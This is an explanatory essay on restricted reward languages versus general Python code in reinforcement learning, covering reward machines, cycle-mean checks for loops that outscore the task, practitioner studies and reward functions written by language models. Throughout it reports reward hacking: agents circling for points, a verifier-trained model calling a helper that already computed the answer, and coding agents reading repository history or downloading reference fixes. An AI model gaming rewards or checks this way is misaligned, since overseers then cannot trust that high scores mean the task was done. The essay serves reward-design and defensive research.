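# Whether restricted reward languages can resist practitioner demand for general-purpose code

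## What a restricted reward language is and what general code takes away

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent, such as a program that controls a robot arm or a language model that fixes bugs, acts in an environment and receives a score. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. After enough rounds, often millions, the agent settles into whatever behaviour scores well. In the textbook setting, the score alone defines the task.

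The reward function is the rule that produces the score. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) points out that somebody has to write it, even when the agent works in the physical world. A language model can now do this. Eureka, a system from 2023, gives a language model the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task. The model writes an executable reward function and revises it after reading the training statistics. According to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026), the resulting rewards beat expert-written ones on 83 percent of 29 tasks. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses GPT-6 Astra to write rewards in a smaller version of the same loop. The Eureka prompt in *RDA* (2026) requires the model to return only a single block of Python.

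A reward function written in Python, a general-purpose language, can loop without limit, import any library or call a remote server. A restricted reward language is a notation that deliberately excludes some of these abilities so that an algorithm can answer questions about a reward without running any training, such as whether the agent can ever reach a given state or whether two rewards ever differ. This property is called analyzability.

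### One task, written twice

Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, uses the following task in a lecture. An agent moves around a grid and must visit locations A, B, C and D in order, again and again, with a reward of 1 for each completed round. The Python function in McIlraith (2021), in *Formal Languages and Automata for Reward Function Specification and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, keeps a global counter and tests it four times. A condensed equivalent looks like this:

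```python
stops = ["A", "B", "C", "D"]
done = 0                      # stops completed in this round

def reward(place):
    global done
    if place != stops[done]:
        return 0
    done = (done + 1) % 4
    return 1 if done == 0 else 0
```

The counter takes only four values, so a machine with four states can represent the same task. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads events from the environment and outputs rewards. The table lists the edges of the four-state machine and of an altered version used in the next part of the example. Any event not in the table leaves the state unchanged and gives no reward.

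| State | Event | Next state | Original reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None visited | A | A visited | 0 | 0 |
| A visited | B | B visited | 0 | 1.2 |
| B visited | C | C visited | 0 | 0 |
| C visited | D | None visited | 1 | 1 |
| B visited | A | A visited | no such edge | 0 |

The Python function and the original machine pay the same amounts for the same behaviour. To the agent, though, the function is what McIlraith calls a black box, which takes in a state and returns a number. The machine can be inspected. For instance, a program can check whether two machines are equivalent by running them side by side and treating each pair of states as one state. *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025) defines this construction formally. Two four-state machines give at most sixteen pairs, and searching those pairs shows whether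 the rewards ever differ. Toro Icarte and colleagues solve the machine itself as a small decision problem, before the agent has taken a step, to work out how much each of its states is worth.

### A loop that pays better than the task

Suppose the designer makes two changes that seem harmless. The first adds a reward of 1.2 for reaching B, because the designer worries that a reward at D alone comes too rarely for the agent to learn from. The second adds the edge in the last row of the table, so that an agent that returns to A after B has to redo that leg.

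The full tour now takes four events and yields a reward of 1.2 + 1 = 2.2, or 0.55 per event. Going back and forth between A and B takes two events and yields 1.2, or 0.6 per event. An agent that learns this reward well will shuttle between A and B and never visit C.

Nobody has to guess which loops to compare. The average reward per edge around a loop is its cycle mean, and Karp (1978) gave an algorithm that finds the extreme cycle mean of any finite graph in time proportional to the number of states multiplied by the number of edges. Karp states it for the minimum; the version for the maximum flips the signs. Pick a starting state. For each state v and each length k up to the number of states n, let F_k(v) be the largest total that a walk of exactly k edges from the start to v can collect. The best cycle mean is then

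max over v of min over k < n of (F_n(v) − F_k(v)) / (n − k),

leaving out any v that no walk of n edges reaches and any k for which no walk of that length ends at v.

Here n is 4. Ignoring events that change nothing, a four-edge walk from "none visited" can end only at "none visited", with a total of 2.2, or at "B visited", with a total of 2.4 (the walk A, B, A, B). In the first case, the only shorter walk to compare with has length zero, which gives (2.2 − 0)/4 = 0.55. In the second, the only one is the two-edge walk worth 1.2, which gives (2.4 − 1.2)/2 = 0.6. The answer is 0.6. The search takes a fraction of a second, whereas a training run might take days.

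The same arithmetic shows how to fix the reward. With a reward of b at B and d at D, the loop averages b/2 per event and the tour (b + d)/4, so the loop scores higher exactly when b is larger than d. With d = 1, lowering b to 0.9 puts the tour ahead, 0.475 to 0.45. Most learning algorithms maximise a discounted sum, in which later rewards count for less, but discounting does not change the ranking when b = 1.2 and d = 1. With a discount factor γ per event, the loop is worth 1.2/(1 − γ²) from "A visited" and the tour (1.2 + γ²)/(1 − γ⁴), so the loop is worth more for every γ between 0 and 1.

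Real time is a bigger complication, because an event may take two steps or two hundred and the agent earns per step. *Efficient Algorithms for Optimum Cycle Mean and Optimum Cost to Time Ratio* (Dasdan, Irani and Gupta, 1999) covers this case with the cycle ratio, which divides the total reward around a loop by the total time the loop takes. If the trips from A to B and from B to A take equally long, the loop between them has a higher ratio than the full tour only when the tour lasts more than about 3.7 times as long as one of those trips. This is true if the tour has four equal legs, but may not be if there is a long corridor between A and B. The function *maximum_cycle_ratio* in Boost, a widely used collection of C++ libraries, computes the best ratio and returns a loop that attains it, but someone has to supply the durations, which come from the environment and not from the machine. The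 machine also doesn't specify whether the door from B back to A is locked, so the search can raise false alarms.

Such loops occur in practice. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned a boat-racing game whose score came from hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but scored on average 20 percent above human players. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes from a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle earned reward for riding towards a goal and lost nothing for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

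Klassen describes the standard remedy, which is to assign each state a potential and make the extra reward equal to the change in potential. No cycle then yields a net benefit from the extra reward (Wiewiora 2003). In the example, if "B visited" had a potential of 1.2 and every other state had zero, the agent would gain 1.2 on arrival and lose it on departure (ignoring discounting), so shuttling would earn nothing and the tour would still earn 1.

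Reward machines written by language models need to be checked for reward hacking, meaning behaviour that scores well without doing the task, as much as those written by people. In *ARM-FM* (2025), a language model drafts the machine, and a second prompt sets up a critic whose instructions include making sure that the reward sizes don't allow such hacking. For loops inside the machine, arithmetic is a more reliable check than a critic's opinion.

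### Why no tool can do this for every Python program

A tool that did the same for arbitrary Python would be limited by Rice's theorem (1953). Under that theorem, no algorithm can correctly answer a yes-or-no question about what a program does when it runs for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them.

No tool can correctly report, for every Python reward function, whether the function ever rewards the A-B loop. If such a tool existed, it could be used to determine whether any program P finishes. A reward function can be written to run P to the end and then give a reward of 1.2 for the loop, so that it rewards the loop if and only if P finishes. Checking that function with the tool would show whether P finishes, and Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

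The theorem applies to the language as a whole, not to each program in it, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) notes. Anyone can analyse the short function above, because it is equivalent to a four-state machine. General code takes away the guarantee that the next reward function will be as easy to analyse. A timeout restores little of that guarantee, because it removes the programs that never finish but still leaves far too many possible inputs and memory contents to search.

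Everyday requests can also cross the boundary into general-purpose code. An ordinary reward machine cannot count without limit, so it cannot express a rule like "give reward only if the agent has seen A exactly as often as D". Users will ask for counters, which are easy to add. But Alechina and Logan note in *Lecture 2* that a reward machine with just two counters can encode anything a Turing machine can, and Rice's theorem then applies.

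Wellesley College's *Rice's Theorem Meets Program Analysis* (2007) lists two responses to the theorem: restrict the system until the questions become decidable, or accept approximate answers. A restricted reward language is an example of the first. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue for restricting whole AI systems, building them from a finite set of operations with proofs of alignment, because no procedure can check an arbitrary finished model.

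### What general code still allows

Teams that stay with Python can still use approximate static analysis, which examines a program without running it and errs on the side of caution. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2024) explains that this kind of analysis covers every possible execution, whereas testing can reveal errors but cannot show that there are none. Interval analysis, one technique in the book, bounds the values that a variable can take. It could show that many reward functions never return more than 1, but it will also flag some functions that are fine.

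Testing can find many faults, though. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated wrong answers designed to fool graders, the components that score a language model's output in training. Deliberately buggy graders accepted 83 percent of the wrong answers in mathematics and 56 percent in a small coding test. Stricter versions accepted none of them, though Ray notes that this doesn't guarantee the same result in other cases. More tellingly, math-verify, an existing open-source checker, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right number without giving it as the final answer. A stricter checker showed the same trade-off as a restricted language, making fewer errors but handling fewer cases. It accepted none of the 60 wrong answers, but it could read only 76 of 100 answers where math-verify could read 90.

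A test can also take account of the agent. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measured, before training, how often a language-model judge accepts each kind of bad answer and how often the untrained model produces that kind. Together, these rates separated the flaws that training went on to exploit from the rest almost perfectly (0.974 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The judge's overall accuracy predicted which flaws would be exploited worse than chance.

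Audits before training still miss problems. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports auditing its training environments before launch and then merging 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Some environments had leaked the answer, in one case through the code's version history.

Sandboxing, which confines what code can read and reach, deals with leaks like that. Before *LEGO-RL* (2026) added its defences, coding agents read the repository's history at rates between 4.6 and 20.5 percent, and 1.9 percent downloaded the reference fix. The defences collapse the history into a single entry while the agent works and restrict network access with a firewall. But a sandbox doesn't change which behaviour the reward favours, so even a perfect one would not stop the A-B loop.

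Analysis also has limits, because it cannot show whether a specification or reward matches what its designer intended. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model learned to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks each program against a formal specification. Some specifications contained a helper function that already computed the answer. The model called the helper, passed the check and took the full reward. The verifier worked correctly, but the specification was wrong. A cycle search has the same limitation. It returns 0.6 and the loop, but someone who knows that the rounds were the goal has to recognise the fault.

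### Cores, escape hatches and three tactics

Hardly any reward language in use is fully restricted. Most have a core, where everything written stays analyzable, and one or more escape hatches, where users can add general-purpose code. In a reward machine, the obvious escape hatch is the labelling function, the code that turns raw observations into events such as "at A".

Designers have tried three tactics for keeping the core worth having:

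- A core with marked and audited extension points admits general-purpose code, but only where the language makes it visible. A reviewer can list the places, count them and read them. This works as long as there are few enough to read.
- An expressiveness budget is a limit fixed in advance, either on which constructs a specification may use or on how costly it may be to run. A checker rejects anything over the limit before it takes effect. Users who need more have to get the limit raised or go elsewhere.
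- A compile-to-automaton pipeline translates every specification into a finite-state machine before training uses it. People can write in a more comfortable notation, such as the temporal logic that Alechina and Logan start from, and anything without a finite-state translation fails to compile. Size is the danger: in the worst case the machine is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

Nothing prevents a language from combining them.

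### Coverage, leakage and the power to refuse

Coverage is the share of real tasks that people can write entirely in the core. A task that needs even one line of Python doesn't count. Leakage is the share of a reward's logic that runs outside the core. There is no agreed unit for leakage, and lines of code are a poor one because a single line can call a large neural network.

The A-B-C-D task shows that the look of a specification can be a poor guide to how much it leaks. In a simulator that tracks the agent's position, the labelling function is four comparisons, and almost nothing leaks. If the same four-state machine is used on a robot with a camera, an image classifier determines whether the robot is at A. An agent can then collect the reward by fooling the classifier, even though the machine passes every check.

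Toro Icarte and colleagues allow a state of a reward machine to hold an entire reward function, so, as they observe, any reward that depends only on the current step fits a degenerate machine with one state. Counting how many rewards "are reward machines" would therefore suggest near-total success for the language even if all the logic were in those functions rather than in the machine's structure.

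Resistance also depends on whether anyone can refuse a specification that goes outside the core. A compiler with no escape hatch can do this automatically, or a reviewer can do it if training runs require their approval. But if a user whose specification fails the check can move the same logic into the environment's own Python code and train anyway, nobody has the power to refuse, and leakage stays low only as long as users find the core convenient.

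## What reward functions are written in today

Whether users find a core convenient depends on what they would write without it. In robotics and control, most reward functions do arithmetic on positions, speeds and forces, and designers find them by trial and error. In language-model training, a reward function often has to read free text, run a program or query another model. Both fields mostly write reward functions in Python, but language-model training uses much more of the language.

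### Trial and error in control

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox et al., 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning and found that 92 percent had used trial and error to design their latest reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi et al., 2021) found the same practice in research on self-driving cars. It reviewed 19 publications, and eight of the research teams gave much the same account of how they had designed the reward. They wrote a weighted sum of measurements, trained a car on it, and then changed the weights or the measurements until the car drove acceptably. Both samples are small, but the answers are nearly unanimous.

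Designers work this way because a reward for only the finished task, like the single point at D in the grid task, often comes too rarely to learn from, so they add extra rewards as hints. At least 13 of the 19 driving publications included such hints, with rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, not changing lanes or steering straight. Knox and colleagues note that it is easy to think of situations where these hints discourage good driving, such as when a car should change lanes to keep away from a pedestrian. It is hard to work out in advance how large a hint should be, so designers try a value and watch the result.

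The right value also depends on the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for one small task and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. When they retrained with a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.99, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.07, where 1 means the same order). They retested one reward function 1,000 times at each setting, and its agents averaged roughly 94,000 points of true performance at 0.8 and 13,000 at 0.99. A team that changes its algorithm or settings may therefore have to revisit a reward function it thought was finished.

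Designers who work this way revise a reward function often, so being able to change it quickly matters more to them than being able to prove something about any one version. In Python, they can add a term in one line and use anything the simulator exposes. Most edits would be just as quick in a restricted language, since they only change a number. Occasionally, though, a designer needs an edit that the language can't express, and this is likely to happen in the middle of an experiment. Expecting even one such edit is a reason to start in Python, whether or not the designer ends up needing it.

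On the other side, every guess costs a training run, so the time that a quick analysis saves grows with the number of guesses.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards. The participants all had training or research experience in reinforcement learning, and most were PhD students. They had an hour to train the best agent they could in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step, the agent has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. It counts as hungry unless it has just eaten. The aim is to spend as few of the 200 steps as possible hungry. Participants picked a learning algorithm and its settings, and filled in four numbers as the reward function, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

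One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that being hungry and thirsty was worst, and that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. This led to the following rewards per step:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1.0 |

The best strategy under these numbers is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking sounds sensible. For a rough calculation, suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the worst case in the smaller of the study's two grids. An agent that makes the trip gets 0.3 on each of the nine steps out, 1.0 on each of the about ten steps it can eat before it gets thirsty, and −1.0 on each of the nine steps back. That comes to 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, and less if the agent gets thirsty on the way out. An agent that never leaves the water gets 0.3 on most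 steps, and would average 0.17 even if it were thirsty on one step in ten. As in the A-B loop, the fault is that a stage on the way to the goal gives more reward per step than the goal does.

Fifty-three percent of participants submitted a reward function that failed in this sense for at least one placement of the food and water. While working, 83 percent made comments that amounted to ranking the four situations by how good they seemed, and only 30 percent mentioned that the agent adds its rewards up over time. One participant who did mention this said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent sit at the water, but still wrote a reward function that gave 0.5 for that situation. Nearly all participants (97 percent) added hints of some kind, although each algorithm on offer could learn the task without them.

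Four numbers are about as restricted as a reward language can get, so restriction alone did not prevent the mistakes, but it did make them easy to find. Booth and colleagues checked every submission with value iteration, a standard algorithm that computes the best strategy directly when the rules of the environment are known. The participants had judged their rewards by training agents and looking at the results. If their notebook had included a button to run value iteration, many of them would probably have caught the error within the hour.

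### Checks that work on any reward function

Some useful checks on a reward function require no training run or restricted language. For example, Knox and colleagues compared the total rewards for a successful drive, a drive that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked.

For example, suppose a reward function gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 20 for a collision. A parked car gets 0. A car that crashes halfway through a 50-kilometre trip gets 25 − 20 = 5, so it scores higher than the parked car. On average, any car that crashes less than once every 20 kilometres scores higher than a parked one.

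Nine of the published reward functions allowed this calculation. Seven gave the crash a higher total than staying parked. All nine had a break-even distance shorter than the paper's rough estimate of how far a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States drives between collisions. Even by the strictest of them, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as that teenager would be acceptable. Real-world safety isn't the standard for one of the nine, which was written for a racing game, but it is for the other eight.

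Knox and colleagues saw no blatant loopholes in these papers, such as cars driving in circles to collect points, and they suggest that trial and error would have caught any. That seems plausible, since anyone watching a trained car would notice circling within minutes. But they couldn't tell by watching whether the penalty for a collision is too small by a factor of 2,000.

Missing documentation made these faults harder to notice. Of the ten publications that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step, and they had to write to the researchers for the missing details. Even a reward language that only required people to state these details in one file would have helped. Undecidability had nothing to do with the delay, since the rewards were weighted sums that anyone could add up.

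*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turns comparisons like these into a score. A person ranks pairs of outcomes, a program ranks the same pairs by total reward, and the score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Eleven practitioners used it to choose between ready-made reward functions for the hunger-and-thirst task. Their success rate at picking a reward that trains a good agent rose by 41 percent with the score, and 82 percent preferred having it to seeing the reward functions alone.

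This is a very small study, and the participants chose rewards but didn't write any. Still, it suggests that practitioners welcome analysis when they don't have to give anything up for it. It also weakens the case for restricted languages, because the score works just as well on Python. It needs only the totals for a few chosen outcomes, which anyone can get by running the code. To be worth adopting, a restricted language has to help answer questions about *all* outcomes, such as whether any loop yields more reward than the task.

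### When a language model does the guessing

Language models have taken over part of this work. Eureka works in rounds: the model writes a batch of reward functions, the system trains an agent on each, and the model then revises only the reward whose agent did best. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows a round in which a robot arm had to press a button. The model wrote eight reward functions, and all of them ran without errors. The best produced an agent that succeeded 89 percent of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. Because results vary this much, it helps to try many candidates, as the eight driving teams did by hand.

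The BIRD benchmark rebuilds 14 published methods as settings of a single program so that researchers can compare them fairly. It tests six of them on 21 simulated robot tasks. A search normally trains 40 agents, in five rounds of eight, and Claude Opus 5 writes every reward. The six methods performed surprisingly alike.

The experiments then switch on 30 design choices one at a time, such as showing the model the environment's source code or keeping a larger population of candidates. None of them replaced Python with a more restricted language. Only four of the 30 clearly helped: testing the saved version of the agent that scored highest on its own reward, summarising the feedback, ranking candidates by task success, and showing the model the last four turns of the conversation.

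The rewards themselves are usually Python functions, but simple ones. Later rounds of revision brought smaller and smaller gains, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* offers a likely reason: most of the functions are weighted sums, and the revisions mainly tune the coefficients. A reward for the button task in this style might look like this:

```python
def reward(hand, button, depth):
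    reach = -distance(hand, button)     # get close to the button
    press = depth                       # push it in
    center = -abs(hand.x - button.x)    # stay lined up with it
    return 1.0 * reach + 5.0 * press + 0.2 * center
```

A typical revision would change 5.0 to 8.0.

The paper doesn't count how many of its rewards are weighted sums, but it does measure how much they change, using EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions after removing differences that can't change the best strategy. A distance of 0 means both favour the same behaviour. On ten robot-arm tasks, random rewards were about 0.65 away from the hand-written reward that comes with each task. The machine-written rewards of three methods were about 0.2 away and those of a fourth about 0.3, and over five rounds the average distance grew by no more than 0.06. This is consistent with small adjustments, although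 a reward whose structure had changed could be equally far away.

The design of some methods supports the same conclusion. RF-Agent, one of the 14, includes separate instructions for changing a reward's structure and for changing its weights, partly to stop the model from only adjusting numbers. Language to Rewards, from 2023, instead builds on the pattern by having its model write code that sets the weights of reward terms people defined in advance. This is in effect a restricted reward language. Language to Rewards adopted it because language models were bad at controlling robots directly, not to prove anything about the rewards.

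So in robot control much of Python's power goes unused. A language with arithmetic, a few functions such as distance, and named quantities from the simulator could probably express most of these rewards without loops, imports or outside calls. It would look quite different from a reward machine, because the button task depends on distances that vary continuously, while the A-B-C-D task consists of a few events in a certain order. A tool could calculate the largest possible value of a weighted sum, or how many centimetres of reaching add as much reward as one centimetre of pressing. It would also need a model of the robot's physics to find out which behaviour gets the most reward.

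BIRD restricts its Python slightly, with a list of forbidden symbols that places a very small limit on what a reward can express. Before training on a reward, it checks that the code parses, defines a function of the expected form, contains none of these symbols and returns finite numbers when run for one step, all within 60 seconds. During development, BIRD also tried a more ambitious check, which tested whether a reward function gives a higher reward to a competent scripted robot than to one that moves at random. A check that runs before training saves time only if it catches mistakes that the reward's writer actually makes, and this one rejected none of about 600 candidates before it was removed.

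### Short formulas that still go wrong

The same paper gives reason to doubt that simple rewards are safe. HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, comes with hand-written rewards for walking and crawling. Each is a short formula that a person can read in full, and it multiplies a few terms for the right posture, a speed close to one metre per second, and little effort.

Of 67 trained agents, 9 scored above 75 percent on these rewards, but human raters judged the movement of all 9 unnatural because the agents flailed their way forward. To test whether the training algorithm caused this, the researchers scripted two motions, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both got comparable scores, so the problem was the reward. The raters were two of the paper's own authors, but this matters less because the cases were not close. Of the 73 naturalness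 ratings for the humanoid, 70 were the lowest possible.

Assistax is a set of tasks in which a robot helps a patient. One agent scored well on the supplied reward for scratching an itch, even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

Neither fault comes from general-purpose code. A restricted language with multiplication could express the humanoid rewards exactly, and a tool could then confirm that they never exceed 1 or that moving at the target speed always helps. The tool could also uncover the backwards hop quickly, but only if someone asked whether the robot can score well while facing the wrong way, and a person who thought of that question would probably have added a term for it.

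### Scoring what a language model did

A simulator can report a gripper's position to the millimetre, but a language model's answer is text or a set of changed files, and most of the work of scoring it is checking whether it is right.

People write reward functions with libraries such as verifiers, an open-source Python library from Prime Intellect. According to Prime Intellect's *Tasksets*, a reward in the current version is a Python method marked `@vf.reward`. The method receives the trace, a record of the whole attempt that includes the messages and tool calls, and can run any Python code before it returns a number.

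The documentation's examples range from trivial to open-ended. One compares the model's reply with the stored answer to an addition problem. Another converts the reply to a number and accepts it if the error is small enough. A third prompts a second language model with the question, the stored answer and the reply to judge whether the reply is correct, and gives a reward of 1 if that model's output contains the letters "yes".

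That last test shows how errors get into short programs. As written, it would accept "I wouldn't say yes" and would reject "Yes" unless the library converts the text to lower case first. If a restricted language had a built-in yes-or-no judge, its designers would have to get this right only once, whereas every author who writes the test in general code could get it wrong.

Earlier versions of verifiers collected an environment's reward functions in a rubric. Prime Intellect's *Introducing Lab* (2026) still uses that word for the part of an environment that scores the model. An environment also includes a dataset of tasks and a harness, the program through which the model works on them. According to AI Engineer (2026), the newest version of verifiers replaces the rubric with labelled functions. (Elsewhere in the field, "rubric" can mean a list of criteria in plain English for a judge model.)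 Each reward function can carry a weight, as Prime Intellect's *Verifiers* shows, so the outermost layer is a weighted sum, as in robotics, but the terms contain different things.

Other training software has much the same interface. PSRL's *RLVR* requires a function that takes the name of the data source, the model's answer, the correct answer and any extra information, and returns a score and an accuracy figure. The software logs the raw correctness of the answers separately from the shaped reward, which is close to Booth and colleagues' recommendation to define the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help the algorithm learn. The popular trainer verl accepts a function with the same four inputs, and Hugging Face's TRL library takes Python functions or a trained reward model. OpenAI's hosted graders are an exception because they offer a menu of fixed checks, with Python as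 one option.

The sums and comparisons that cover most of robotics run out quickly:

| Task | What the reward has to find out | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Whether the reply equals the stored answer | A comparison |
| Harder mathematics | Whether two differently written expressions are equal | A parser, often with computer algebra |
| Fixing a bug | Whether the repaired program works | A sandbox and a test suite |
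| An open-ended question | Whether two texts mean the same thing | A call to another model |
| A long task with tools | What the agent did and what it left behind | The full trace and access to the agent's files |

The bottom rows are becoming more common. Prime Intellect announced *verifiers v1*, a redesign, in July 2026. It is for agents that run for hundreds of turns, summarise their own history when it gets too long and hand work to sub-agents. The record of such a run branches. The software around the agent can run commands and read or write files in its sandbox. It can also rewrite certain tools' responses to the agent, for instance to block a way of cheating. A reviewer who read only the reward function would miss this rewriting, even though it affects which behaviour scores well.

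### How many environments there are

The Environments Hub is a public website where people share tasks together with their reward functions. Prime Intellect's *Environments Hub* (2025) announced its opening on August 27, 2025. Two months later, *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) reported more than 400 environments. By February 10, 2026, there were over 1,000 from more than 250 creators, according to Prime Intellect. Its undated home page, *Own Your Intelligence*, gives the newest figure, more than 2,500.

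These are the company's own counts, and it paid bounties for some of the growth, so they don't measure spontaneous demand very well. They do show that people are building on Python, because the Hub is also a Python package registry and each environment is a Python package that lists its dependencies. A restricted reward language would have to fit into a collection of thousands of packages that already assume Python.

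The breakdown is different when tasks are counted instead of environments. In July 2026 Prime Intellect offered about 365,000 tasks for agents in 23 collections. About 198,000 were software engineering tasks, 137,600 involved searching for information and 28,600 took place in a terminal. People who use ready-made tasks like these often write no reward function. For example, someone who loads tasks in Harbor, a popular format, inherits their reward.

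This makes coverage easy to inflate. The usual way to score a software task is to run the project's tests. A restricted language with one built-in operation, "the tests pass", could therefore express the rewards for most of those 198,000 tasks, and its coverage would appear very high. But the tests are general-purpose programs, different for each project, and they would determine nearly all of the score, so leakage would be close to total.

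The part of a reward that stays in the core could still be worth analysing. Suppose a reward gives 1 point if the tests pass, adds up to 0.5 for style as judged by another model, and subtracts 0.1 for every thousand words. A correct, stylish answer of 12,000 words gets 1 + 0.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, while a short, stylish answer that fails the tests gets almost 0.5. A tool can find that conflict from the range of each term, without inspecting the tests or the judge.

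### Need, libraries and habit

Someone might write a reward in Python because no restricted language can express it, because Python has a library that does the hard part, or because the surrounding code is already in Python. A restricted language can meet the first need only with an escape hatch that allows general code. It could meet the second by offering the most popular libraries as built-in operations. If the reason is habit or the convenience of familiar tools, the language could in principle win users over by being pleasant to use, but making it more expressive would help little.

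For robot control, the evidence suggests fairly strongly that reward designers don't need general-purpose code. The eight driving teams all used weighted sums, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes most machine-written rewards as weighted sums too. The logic of their final rewards is therefore usually not why these designers keep using Python. They may still value the freedom to try something unusual along the way, and the paper covers only robotics.

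It is much harder to tell whether people write rewards in Python because they need its libraries or out of habit. The common simulators provide their data in Python, so a reward written in Python needs no translation. That could be dependence on a library or just convenience, and the published rewards would look the same either way. When a language model writes the reward, the person may not have chosen a language at all, because the prompt asks for Python (as Eureka's does) and language models tend to write Python anyway.

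Language-model training does need some general-purpose code, because a weighted sum can't determine whether a program works. But the code people write is often just a line or two around a call to a parser, a test runner or a judge. Whether they need a general-purpose language or only good libraries depends on how often they have to change the tools they call. A single built-in mathematics checker would be enough for thousands of environments if they all use the same checker unchanged, but it would fail most of them if every team adjusts the checker for its own data. The Hub's totals don't show which case is closer to the truth.

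There is hardly any direct evidence for habit as an explanation, only a remark or two. Booth and colleagues suggest trying reward machines, since people might make fewer mistakes with more structure. They add that reward machines are "taboo" in reinforcement learning because they may lead people to hand-pick the features an agent should attend to, which researchers prefer to leave to learning. If that is right, some researchers would reject a restricted language even if it could express everything they need. But the remark is an observation in a discussion section, and nobody in the study rejected such a language.

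None of these studies let people choose between Python and a restricted language. The 30 participants in the grid task had four numbers and no Python. The BIRD experiments kept Python throughout, and so does verifiers. The fact that most rewards are written in Python is therefore weak evidence of how many people would switch to a restricted language if one were available. A direct test would offer both options in one tool and record when and why users abandon the restricted language. An easier test would take a few hundred public packages from the Environments Hub and count how many reward functions only compare values, how many call a standard library without changing it, and how many contain their own logic.

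## Reward machines: compiling task descriptions to automata

Booth and colleagues suggested that people might make fewer mistakes if they wrote rewards as reward machines. A group centred on the University of Toronto introduced these machines in 2018, and other researchers have extended them many times since. Reward machines can be analysed, and an agent with access to the structure of its reward can also learn faster. The faster learning gives people who don't care about proofs a reason to accept the restriction.

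### The definition and a coffee delivery

Toro Icarte and colleagues start from a list of relevant events, such as "at the coffee machine". A reward machine over these events has five parts:

- a finite set of states, U
- a start state, u₀
- a finite set of terminal states, F, which end the episode (F is empty for tasks that never end)
- a transition function, δᵤ, which takes the current state and the set of events that are true at this step, and returns the next state
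- a state-reward function, δᵣ, which assigns to each state in U a function from environment state, action and next environment state to a number

The labelling function, L, is outside the machine. It takes the same three inputs (environment state, action, next environment state) and returns the set of events that are true. In a *simple* reward machine, such as the A-B-C-D machine, δᵣ takes the current machine state and that set of events, and returns a plain number.

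The paper's running example is an office laid out as a grid. The agent picks up coffee by stepping on a coffee location, delivers it by stepping on the office location, and breaks any decoration it steps on. Its task is to deliver one coffee without breaking anything. Each cell in the table gives the next state and the reward.

| State | Coffee | Office | Decoration | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
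| No coffee | Has coffee, 0 | No coffee, 0 | End, 0 | No coffee, 0 |
| Has coffee | Has coffee, 0 | End, 1 | End, 0 | Has coffee, 0 |

Suppose the agent enters the office first. The labelling function returns {office}, the machine stays in "no coffee" and the reward is 0. The agent then reaches the coffee, the labelling function returns {coffee}, and the machine moves to "has coffee", again with a reward of 0. In the corridor, the labelling function returns the empty set and the machine stays in "has coffee". When the agent enters the office again, the machine moves to its terminal state and gives a reward of 1.

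The agent stood in the same place on both visits but got different rewards. A reward that depends only on the current step can't do this if the environment records only the agent's position. The machine adds the missing memory, so training software gives the agent the machine's state along with its position, and any standard learning algorithm can then handle the task.

### From an expression to a machine

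Drawing a reward machine by hand becomes tedious as the number of states grows. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte et al., 2019) proposes letting people write in whichever formal notation suits them and using a compiler to translate it into a reward machine. It lists several temporal logics, regular expressions, and parts of TLA+ (a language for designing concurrent systems) and Golog (a language for programming agents). Learning algorithms then need to support only reward machines.

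A specification in this scheme is a list of pairs, each consisting of an amount r and a condition φ. At every step, the agent receives r if the whole history up to that point satisfies φ. The compiler works in two stages:

1. It translates each condition into a deterministic finite automaton, a finite-state machine that is in an accepting state exactly when the history so far satisfies the condition.
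2. It runs all the automata side by side. Each state of the reward machine is a combination of one state from each automaton, and the reward for a step is the sum of the amounts whose automata land in an accepting state.

In the coffee task, c stands for a step that reaches coffee, o for one that reaches the office, d for one that reaches a decoration and n for any other step. A first attempt at describing the task, ignoring decorations, is the regular expression `.*c.*o.*`, where a dot matches any step and a star means any number of repetitions. It matches any run in which the agent reaches coffee and later the office.

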